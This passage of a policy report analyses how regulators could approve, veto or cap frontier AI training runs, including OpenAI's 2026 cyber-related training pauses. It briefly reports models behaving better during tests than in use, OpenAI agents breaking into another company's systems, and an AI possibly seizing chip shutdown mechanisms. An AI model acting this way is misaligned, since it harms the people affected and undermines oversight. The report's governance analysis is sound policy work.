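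Under authorisation, the regulator decides when the firm may launch and when it must withdraw, while the firm decides only how long to keep testing. A regulator with both powers could always achieve the same result as one with only the power to order withdrawal, so withdrawal power alone never does better than authorisation in this model.

If there is no spillover benefit, full liability alone achieves the best outcome for society. If the benefit is small, authorisation combined with some liability achieves it, because the regulator can set the right launch and withdrawal standards while damages discourage excessive testing of poor products. If the benefit is large, the regulator should use authorisation without liability and set both standards more leniently than it would if it could choose the amount of testing directly, so that the firm doesn't give up too soon. If the regulator can use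 only one, liability is better below a certain level of spillover benefit and authorisation is better above it.

This is also an argument for protecting an approved developer from lawsuits, but only when its product greatly benefits other people. The US Supreme Court has held that federal approval shields makers of medical devices from some claims (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008) but doesn't shield drug makers from lawsuits under state law (*Wyeth v. Levine*, 2009).

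Henry and colleagues find the predicted leniency in aviation, where one aircraft manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. This is weak support for the theory, since the regulator might have been lenient because it lacked staff or had grown too close to the industry. Henry and colleagues themselves note that industries can capture specialised regulators.

Applying the model to training runs is an inference, and several of its assumptions fit badly. In the main model, damages build up over time, which gives the firm a reason to withdraw. If the harm comes all at once, as in a disaster, the damage is already done and only an order will make the firm withdraw. Testing is also harmless in the model, but an AI system can be stolen or cause harm during training. Finally, the firm in the model can pay whatever it owes. Dropping these three assumptions strengthens the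 case for deciding before training. But the model also includes a regulator that sees every test result and wants only what is best for society, and the case for approval is weaker without such a regulator.

Liability works for harm that the developer can pay for and victims can trace to it, such as the cost of a break-in at another company. A stop order works for dangers that become visible early enough for someone to act. Approval makes most sense for sudden harm too large for anyone to pay for, provided the regulator can tell good runs from bad better than chance. A veto makes sense when unexamined runs are usually safe. If the regulator can't yet judge runs at all, notice at least gives it data to learn from.

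A law can also combine approval with a later review. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities that are costly to undo and whose effect on others becomes clearer only after they begin. They work out when a regulator should commit to not reopening its decision. In the earlier example of mid-run tests, that commitment would have cost society $4.6 billion.

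### Sharing votes and vetoes among several parties

Several parties could share power over a run, rather than one regulator holding it alone. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe how hardware might enforce this. Manufacturers would modify AI chips, or their software, to start a large job only after every required party had signed it with a cryptographic key. Within one country, the parties could include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They would vote digitally on large training runs and large uses of trained models, and could veto them. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open.

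Sastry and colleagues call shared control over training runs speculative and say that only extreme circumstances may justify it. Shared control would prevent one reckless developer from acting alone, but it would also give great power to everyone with a veto. They warn that giving many groups a veto has blocked desirable projects in other fields, sometimes even hindering the goals the vetoes were meant to serve. Each party would also need to know enough about the run to judge it, and the details might be trade secrets. A cryptographic proof could perhaps confirm a fact about a run without revealing anything else, but this needs more research. Sastry and colleagues also warn that attackers, or an AI system pursuing its own ends, might take over mechanisms for switching chips off remotely.

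Suppose veto holders judge independently, and each wrongly refuses 10% of good runs and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones. A good run then gets past n veto holders with probability 0.9ⁿ, and a bad run with probability 0.2ⁿ. The table uses the earlier mix of nine good runs to one bad.

| Who must agree | Good runs that go ahead | Bad runs that go ahead | Average gain if a bad run has a 1% chance of disaster | Average gain if it has a 5% chance |
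|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | $7.1bn | $5.5bn |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% | $6.5bn | $6.2bn |
| All of three | 73% | 0.8% | $5.9bn | $5.8bn |
| All of five | 59% | 0.03% | $4.8bn | $4.8bn |
| Any two of three | 97% | 10% | $7.8bn | $6.9bn |

When a bad run has a 5% chance of disaster, adding a second veto improves the result, but adding a third makes it worse, because almost no bad runs remain to catch and each new veto holder still refuses a tenth of the good ones. A majority vote among three reviewers does better than any number of vetoes in both columns, because one reviewer's mistake no longer decides the outcome. For much worse disasters, however, vetoes would do better, since a majority vote would still let through about one bad run in ten.

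The reviewers' independence matters as much as their number. If three reviewers all rely on the developer's briefing and make the same mistakes, giving each a veto or taking a majority vote works no better than having a single reviewer. Paying for one separate set of tests would probably be better than giving another party a veto based on the same documents.

### Approval on the model of medicines

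The best-known proposals for approval copy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company may sell it. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how licences could apply to AI at three stages: assembling the chips, training the model and releasing it. In an example based on OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model there and another to release it. The licence conditions could include protection against theft, regular tests during training, and monitoring after release.

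Smith also considers a single licence, required only for release, that a developer could get only if it had trained the model safely. That would be simpler, but the developer could be refused after paying for everything. If refusal would cost it the full $10 billion because it had no other use for the model, it would start a run with a 0.1% chance of disaster only if it thought refusal less than about 37% likely. Like *Frontier AI Regulation*, Smith argues that controlling release alone would not address theft during training. He also warns that loopholes could leave serious threats uncovered, while overly broad rules could protect a few dominant companies from competition.

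Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether the comparison with drugs holds. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may continue. They call the regulator's power a veto, but in this report's terms it is an approval right.

The main argument for requiring both tests and approval is that each requirement strengthens the other. The regulator can insist on good tests because the firm needs its approval, and the test results give the regulator a basis for its decision. A firm will test more if its regulator demands stronger evidence than the firm itself would want. Even a firm with profitable products on the market has a reason to behave well, because it will need approval for its next product. A developer that expects to train a new model every year is in a similar position,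 though this is an inference.

The system depends on conditions that drug regulation took the better part of a century to develop. The regulator must be able to say what counts as a new product, know which firms are making one, see that tests take place, and measure the risks. Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI meets these conditions poorly:

- Other companies can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, which may change its risks. It is then unclear whether it is still the product that the regulator approved.
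- Drug trials look for known harms, such as liver damage, in samples large enough for statistics. Nobody has a comparable list of catastrophic harms from AI or a good way to give them probabilities.
- Testers mostly look for failures they have already imagined. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis missed a sufficiently severe fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better during tests than in use.
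- A developer can hide tests or whole models more easily than a drug company can hide a clinical trial, and a developer in another country may escape the rules altogether.

Some of these objections apply less to training runs than to finished models. A very large run has an owner, a location and a starting date, and Carpenter and Ezell note that computing companies may be able to detect it. High costs may also keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. But before training starts, there is no finished model to test. The closest equivalent to early drug trials would be the developer's small trial runs, which may not reveal an ability that appears only at full size.

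Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. For decades, the United States could only inspect most drugs and remove them from the market. It added review before sale in the 1930s. AI regulators could likewise begin with notice and reporting and use what they learn to design better tests. But a catastrophe might happen while they are still learning, a problem Carpenter and Ezell recognise but don't solve. This risk is a reason to give regulators the power to issue emergency stop orders from the beginning, even if they aren't ready to approve every run.

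### When a weak safety rule makes a product less safe

All the calculations so far assume that a rule changes only the behaviour of the company it applies to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) instead describes two companies that build a product in turn. A general developer trains a model and makes it safe to some level. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the model for medical use, can then raise that level. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. The regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company, and each company either complies or withdraws from the project.

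In the simplest version, the developer brings safety to x and the specialist raises it to y. Revenue is y, the developer's cost is x², and the specialist's cost is (y − x)². If they split revenue equally, their gains are

developer: y/2 − x²

specialist: y/2 − (y − x)²

Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company gains 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the developer contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.49 alone or abandon the project. The specialist complies because it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The developer's gain rises to 0.245, and the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.49. A weaker rule can reduce safety further. With these numbers, a minimum of 0.38 also makes the developer stop contributing,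 and the safety level falls to 0.38.

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some minimum below the unregulated level has this effect when it applies only to the specialist. The proof assumes that safety is the only quality that matters and that costs rise with the square of the improvement. They find the same effect in many simulations that add the product's performance as a second quality.

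Regulating both companies can solve the problem. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the product's safety doubles and each company's gain rises to 0.25. Both companies would have preferred this arrangement from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its share without a rule.

The result depends on customers paying for safety and on the specialist being able to repair what the developer neglects, and it doesn't account for harm to third parties. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum never reduced safety spending, so such rules don't always backfire. The result concerns a minimum standard, so applying it to approval rights or vetoes is an inference. It is most relevant where a law controls the companies that adapt a model but not the developer that trained it. A developer that releases its own model has nobody to pass the safety work to.

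## Choosing which runs need permission and how far it reaches

Nobody proposes that a regulator approve a student's training of a small model on a laptop. A law that requires permission for training runs therefore needs a trigger, which is the fact about a run or a company that makes the rule apply. The law must also specify how much of a run one permission covers.

### Compute thresholds

The most common trigger is a compute threshold, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act. Its main advantage is that developers have to plan a run's computation in advance, so the regulator can tell whether it must make a decision before most of the money is spent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the threshold as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

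A threshold also gives developers a reason to keep their runs below it. Suppose the $10 billion run from the earlier example is just over the limit, and a slightly smaller run would earn the developer $5 billion instead of $5.9 billion. If an application costs $0.2 billion and each month of waiting costs $0.5 billion, the developer will choose the smaller run whenever the review takes more than about six weeks, even if approval is certain. This choice is harmless, and perhaps useful, if the smaller run is also safer. But it defeats the rule if the developer makes up the lost ability in a way the threshold doesn't count.

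*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways around a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a finished model (train it further on selected data), use an existing model to help train a new one, expand a trained model instead of starting again, or run more computation each time someone uses the model. The table gives the paper's estimates, with an example of each method for a limit of 10²⁶ operations.

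| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2% better performance once it reaches 14.4% of the original training computation | Count it above 15% | 9 × 10²⁵ plus 2 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning counts as 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Reusing a model | Saves up to about nine-tenths of the computation | Allow for the saving | A run of 2 × 10²⁵ could count as 2 × 10²⁶ |
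| Expanding a model | Saves 20–76% | Allow for the saving | A run of 5 × 10²⁵ counts as anything from 6 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| More computation at use | 100 to 1,000 times more at use saves about 99% in training | Take it into account | A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ |

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind these estimates weren't designed to measure savings. The range for expansion is so wide that a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether the same run needs permission. A law would also have to add linked runs together. Five rounds of fine-tuning that each use 14% of the original computation add up to 70% of it, although no single round would count on its own.

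Even developers who aren't trying to avoid the rule would struggle to agree on how much computation a training run used. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include computation used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run after a failure. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its use might count as training. These questions can be settled, but two US states could settle them differently, and their laws would then cover different models.

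### Cost, capabilities and company spending

A limit on cost would capture reinforcement learning better than a limit on operations, because a dollar buys fewer operations in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. At the midpoints of Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip prices and utilisation, a developer that spends $400 million on pre-training uses about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If it moves more than three-quarters of that money to reinforcement learning, the total falls below 10²⁶, even though the developer has spent just as much and the model may be just as dangerous. But under a cost limit, a developer that owns its chips could charge itself a low price for them, so the law would have to set a standard price per chip-hour. A fixed dollar limit would also allow more computation every year as chips improve.

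Measured capabilities indicate danger more directly, but there is no model to test before pre-training starts. Unless the regulator relies on forecasts, a capability trigger can therefore govern only whether a run continues or a model goes on sale. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to identify. If finding one brings a developer under the rule, the developer has a reason not to look. It could also avoid the rule by dividing abilities between models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons becomes dangerous when used with a weaker model that has this knowledge. Compulsory tests by someone other than the developer would help more when developers avoid looking than when they divide abilities between models.

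Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rule to the company. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to this year. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's processes fail. A drug already on the market doesn't normally become riskier because of what its maker does later, so it makes more sense to regulate drugs one at a time. A company rule can also cover dangers that don't come from any particular model, such as the theft of a valuable training method.

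A developer could most obviously avoid this trigger by splitting its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among the five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Smaller companies are a harder problem. By the earlier estimates, a company that spends $1 billion on research computing spends $100 million to $230 million of it on final runs, which could pay for one run of 10²⁶ operations. The two triggers would therefore catch similar developers. But a company that copied known methods could skip most of the exploration and train such a model for well under $1 billion in total. It might also be able to get the chips, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the frontier laboratories. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that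 dangerous abilities may spread to many such companies, and say they have no very good answer.

A company trigger also leaves open which of the company's decisions need permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers disclose new capabilities at regular intervals and report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Requiring approval for those decisions would be a big step, because the developer would judge for itself which ones were major. It seems better to use the company trigger to require notice, so that the regulator hears about unusual plans, and a threshold on total training computation to require permission.

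### Whether scale still drives progress

That combination makes sense only if the amount of computation is still related to danger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that most laws on advanced AI assume that larger pre-training runs drive progress, and that this was ceasing to be true. Leading developers had reportedly found their latest big runs disappointing, and training text was limited. One estimate put the world's supply of usable text at about 300 trillion tokens (pieces of words), while leading models already used around 15 trillion. If progress came from other methods, more companies could reach the frontier, and regulators would no longer have a short list of developers to watch.

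Later evidence supports part of this argument. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI increased pre-training about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, but OpenAI quietly retired it, and developers turned to reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, so 18 months of gains came from later training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training its base model. The page is marketing material, but it relays a statement by Cursor.

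But Poleg's *Frontier training compute* finds that the record amount of computation used for training was still rising exponentially as of August 2026, although recent estimates are uncertain. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its pre-training problems. Epoch AI cautions that data on reinforcement learning is limited and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. So a threshold that counts only pre-training is out of date, but one that counts all training should still identify the largest projects. It would need to apply whenever the running total crosses the limit, which might happen months after pre-training ends.

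Training thresholds don't count the computation used to run a model after training, so permission to train would have to come with conditions on use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls thresholds a useful pre-screen and rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems in use. For fifteen of them, a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially, though it may not withstand someone determined to defeat it.

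### Permission in stages

Suppose a proposed $10 billion run is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 1% chance of disaster. The first kind is worth $9 billion to society and the second loses $9 billion, so approving the whole run at once is worth nothing on average:

0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 9 = 0

Now suppose the first $2 billion of the budget pays for a harmless stage that reveals which kind of run it is. The regulator permits only that stage, then lets the good run finish and stops the bad one. Society expects to gain

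0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 2 = 3.5

billion dollars. The developer would accept these terms, because it expects to gain 0.5 × 5.9 − 0.5 × 2 = $1.95 billion.

The advantage can disappear if the first stage is dangerous. Let d be the chance that the first stage of a bad run causes a disaster. (For a good run, the 0.1% already includes any danger in the first stage.) Half of the proposed runs are bad and a disaster costs $2,000 billion, so society's gain falls to 3.5 − 1,000d, which reaches zero when d is 0.35%, or about a third of the bad run's total danger. Testing errors also reduce the gain. If the regulator wrongly stops a share a of good runs and passes a share b of bad ones, the gain when the first stage is harmless is 3.5 − 5.5a − 3.5b.

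| First stage | Test | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Always right | $3.5bn |
| 0.2% chance of disaster if the run is bad | Always right | $1.5bn |
| 0.5% chance of disaster if the run is bad | Always right | −$1.5bn |
| Harmless | Stops 10% of good runs, passes 20% of bad ones | $2.25bn |
| Harmless | Wrong 40% of the time for either kind | −$0.1bn |

The best place for a break is therefore after a cheap, safe stage from which the regulator can learn a lot. An early break also limits the problem of forced approval. If $2 billion has been spent, a well-meaning regulator would let a run that wasn't worth starting continue only if the run's risk was between 0.55% and 0.65%. If $8 billion has been spent, that range extends to 0.95%.

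AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* puts breaks of this kind between the period before training, training for broad competence, training for specific tasks and the period before release. Developers would seek permission for high-risk models, and training very high-risk ones would be a serious crime. *Keep the Future Human* goes much further and describes metered training, in which hardware allows a fixed amount of computation and then stops until someone renews the permission. Small increments would give the regulator almost continuous control, but also more opportunities to make mistakes. If a good run had an independent 5% chance of being refused at each of ten renewals, it would have only about a 60% chance of finishing.

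### A quota with freedom below it

In the staged example, the regulator sees the test result. Often the developer will know more. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper than their *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what a regulator should do if it doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. Their model works as follows:

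1. A technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer and the regulator begin with the same estimate of the odds.
2. As in the later paper, the developer can enlarge the technology but not shrink it. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the number of operations used in training as one possible measure of its size.
3. As the technology grows, the developer privately learns about its effects.
4. For any given odds, the developer wants at least as large a technology as the regulator does, for example because it ignores some harm to others.
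5. The regulator sets a payment for each size at which the developer might stop. The payment can't depend on whether the technology turns out to be harmful.

The regulator looks for the rule with the highest expected result under the worst possible pattern of private learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed fee combined with a hard quota achieves this. The developer pays once to take part and nothing more as it grows, but may not exceed the quota.

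An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each unit of size is worth 1 to both parties if the technology is beneficial and costs both of them 1 if it is harmful. A harmful technology of size L also does 0.1 × L² of damage to other people, which only the regulator counts. If q is the probability that the technology is beneficial, the regulator's expected gain is

(2q − 1) × L − (1 − q) × 0.1 × L²

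At q = 80%, the regulator's expected result is highest at a size of 15, where it equals 4.5. The developer ignores the last term, so it wants to grow as far as it can whenever q is above 50%. If the technical maximum is 100, the regulator's expected result without a quota is −140.

The regulator benefits from leaving the developer free to decide below the quota, because the developer stops short of it only out of caution that the regulator shares. But a charge that rises with the size of the run could make the developer stop when the regulator would rather it continued.

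The regulator learns very little from a developer's wish to go past the quota. A developer that is 95% confident and one that is 60% confident both want to reach 100, but a regulator that shared their confidence would choose 90 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no schedule of payments can reliably separate these two developers when the regulator has to allow for every pattern of learning. The danger is greatest with technologies whose harm comes in rare disasters, because each month without a disaster makes the developer a little more optimistic, and under a charge proportional to size, even a weakly optimistic developer can expand much too far.

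The fee complicates the advice because the quota depends on how much the regulator values revenue. The quota maximises the sum of the developer's and the regulator's expected gains, both judged by the starting odds, and the fee equals the developer's expected gain from reaching the quota. In the example, a regulator that valued revenue as highly as everything else would set a quota of 30 and a fee of 18, accepting more danger in exchange for money. As revenue matters less, the quota approaches 15, the size the regulator would choose for itself. A safety regulator should probably give revenue little weight and set a quota near 15.

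If the regulator also learns, the quota should change with the regulator's evidence, like the cap in *Technology Speed Limits*. If we ignore the value of what the regulator might learn later, a rise in its confidence from 80% to 90% would raise the quota in the example from 15 to 40. A developer's assurances wouldn't change the quota. For training runs, this suggests a limit on computation that the regulator raises after its own tests. Runs below the limit would need no further approval. However, the guarantee assumes a single developer, and guarding against the worst case will sometimes hold back a developer that knows its technology is safe.

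### Going slowly while everyone learns

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a different kind of rule because they assume something different about learning. They study how quickly the sectors of an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might lead to a disaster, after which some sectors can't stop using it. In their model, people learn as time passes without a disaster, and they learn at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology.

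Adoption should then start slowly and speed up later. In their numerical example, there is at first a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. If no disaster has occurred, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The more powerful technology should spread more slowly because it can do more damage, and because a short delay gives up little compared with such large future gains.

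Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the damage they don't bear would correct this if the government could set it separately for each sector. If it can't, it could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others adopt it.

Whether a pause on training runs would be useful depends on whether people learn by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they always do. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's main model, people learn only by enlarging the technology, so they would learn nothing during a pause. A quota remains the best rule in an extension of that model where people also learn as time passes. Researchers can learn a good deal by studying existing AI models, but some abilities may appear only in larger ones. That favours small increases with time for study between them over a long halt or a single large step. Applying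 Acemoglu and Lensman's result to training is an inference, since they analyse adoption across an economy. They also note that early use might speed up learning or add to the danger.

### A tiered licence

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* turns several of these choices into a concrete scheme. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes an independent US agency with three licences:

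- A training licence for any model above 10²⁵ operations. The applicant must present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a dangerous system.
- A compute licence for data centres and cloud providers above 10¹⁷ operations per second. They must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence for companies that build on a licensed model. They must declare its purpose, and approval is automatic if the application closely resembles a licensed one and adds no significant capability.

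A separate board could change the thresholds and order the shutdown of dangerous models. Some bans would apply to models of any size, including those on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and on AI that improves or develops other AI systems. These bans would partly prevent avoidance, since developers couldn't escape them by staying under a threshold.

The thresholds would cover much more than frontier development. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs only $12 million to $56 million. The compute licence would apply to a site with about 100 of the chips they assume, which would take more than twelve years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A limit that low makes it hard to hide a large run by spreading it across small sites, but it would also burden many data centres that could never train a frontier model. The ban on AI systems developing other AI systems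 would, read literally, outlaw much of the research that Anthropic's models already do. The proposal also sets no deadline for the agency's decisions. Raising the training threshold and reducing the compute licence to record-keeping for small sites would keep most of the protection with a much smaller burden.

### Rivals abroad and relocation

A common objection to any permission rule is that it only moves dangerous runs elsewhere. A developer refused in one country could rent chips in another, or a foreign rival could overtake it. Foreign rivals are fairly close. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities. Its developer, Z.ai, is Chinese, so a US refusal wouldn't bind it.

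A rival's run abroad isn't in itself a reason to approve a dangerous one at home. If the foreign run will happen either way, refusing a domestic run with a 1% chance of disaster still saves society $9 billion. Refusal can do harm if it causes a foreign run to replace the domestic one. Suppose the replacement has a 2% chance of disaster because its developer is less careful. It would lose the world $29 billion, so refusing the domestic run is worthwhile only if the chance of causing the replacement is below about 31%. If the replacement were no riskier than the domestic run, refusal would never make things worse. This calculation leaves out any military or political harm from falling behind, which is often the main concern of people who object that a rival will go ahead anyway.

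The lead of six or seven months also may not be fixed. If rivals rely on copying the leader's methods, slowing the leader might slow them too. Even if rivals didn't slow down, a two-month review would use up at most a third of the lead.

Whether a developer can avoid a rule by relocating depends largely on what the rule covers. If it covers domestic data centres, the developer can rent chips abroad without moving its staff. A rule that covers the company and every firm it controls is harder to avoid, unless the company is willing to move its headquarters. A rule about sales would also reach foreign developers that want customers in the country, though not someone who downloads a model's files. Long contracts for chips and power make a sudden move expensive, but less so if the supplier has data centres in several countries.

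International agreement would close more of the gaps. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* considers several reasons for governments to cooperate, including that companies can move to countries with weaker rules, and finds strong benefits from joint oversight of compute providers. If the main countries hosting large data centres all required providers to report very large runs, a developer would gain much less by renting compute abroad.

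None of this would stop a run that a foreign government wants. US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China may slow such a run, but they don't let the United States decide whether it starts. Controls on use wouldn't make up for this, since Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that operates the AI system itself.

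## Giving the decision to a board, a trust or an outside evaluator

Developers can share decisions about training without a law requiring it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some power over the company to people who have no duty to make it money, and since the summer of 2026 both have let outside researchers examine their work from inside the company. These arrangements restrain a training run only if someone outside management can refuse it or make management want to stop.

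### One power over releases, another over directors

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first, chief executive Sam Altman helped lead the committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Pushing Towards AGI With New Sam Altman Led Safety Group* (2024). By September, the committee had a new chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and no longer included Altman. Peters reported for The Verge that the committee could now delay a launch over safety concerns and company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases.

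In 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, set terms for the change. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, not the business, as Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* also records, and its chair may not sit on the board of the business. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. When directors of the business decide on safety, they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholder returns.

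These terms explicitly give the committee the power to stop a release, but not a training run. The committee might influence training indirectly by requiring a safety measure before a run continues, but that is much weaker than a stated right to refuse the run. The Foundation's board chooses the committee's members from its own directors, so no regulator appoints them. The committee also depends on management for much of its information. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks, a group of staff judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, management decides what to do, and the committee oversees that decision. Management could therefore keep real authority even over releases.

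Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no power over any particular model. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 and provided for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It also gave the Trust a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent. Anthropic must notify the Trust of certain major corporate decisions. Under the 2024 version of the company's safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer judged whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and the company then informed the board and the Trust.

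Electing directors is a slow way to influence a training run. Pre-training can finish within weeks, so trustees who objected to a run would probably have to persuade the directors already in office.

### Who decided in 2026

A company can also promise to stop under certain conditions. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes two versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier one implied a commitment to pause if the capabilities of Anthropic's models outpaced its evidence that they were safe. The later one let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. In February 2026 the company "dialed back" its commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant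 lead over a competitor.

This condition is defensible because, in Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. But the new wording drops the promise when the developer's lead is small, and in the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, that is when a leader is most tempted to cut corners. The promise is also a weak substitute for an outside veto because Anthropic could rewrite it on its own authority.

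OpenAI stopped some of its training in 2026. In early August, its own tests led it to conclude that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems, which added to the urgency.

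The table draws on two OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The last row draws on a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| What stopped | Dates | What OpenAI did before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; announced on 18 August | Strengthened its research environments and widened its monitoring |
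| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold until 28 August | Put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Tested its defences, fixed faults, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems |

OpenAI didn't name, in either post, an outside body whose consent it needed to stop or restart training. It didn't name its Safety and Security Committee as the decision-maker either, although management may have consulted it privately. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of Astra's delay. Press accounts of the October restart mention no outside approval. On this evidence, nobody outside OpenAI held a veto over any of these decisions. OpenAI announced the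 restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the public had no chance to object beforehand.

OpenAI wrote that the pauses brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it watches. The company also gave its staff an internal stop rule that works faster than any outside board could. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

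A developer that decides for itself how long to pause will tend to pause too briefly. At the invented cost of $0.5 billion a month used earlier, a two-week pause costs about $0.25 billion. A developer that could pay at most $100 billion after a disaster would gain only if the pause cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.25 percentage points. If the pause cost society the same amount and the disaster would do $2,000 billion of damage, society would gain from any cut of more than 0.0125 points. Fear of lawsuits, new laws or lost customers would narrow this gap, and may have done so at OpenAI.

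### What embedded evaluators can see

In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. OpenAI had already completed a trial that summer with one researcher each from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work at the company, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives some of the terms. In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment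 Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | People and time | What they examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | The system that monitors AI agents | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and they couldn't disclose what it removed |
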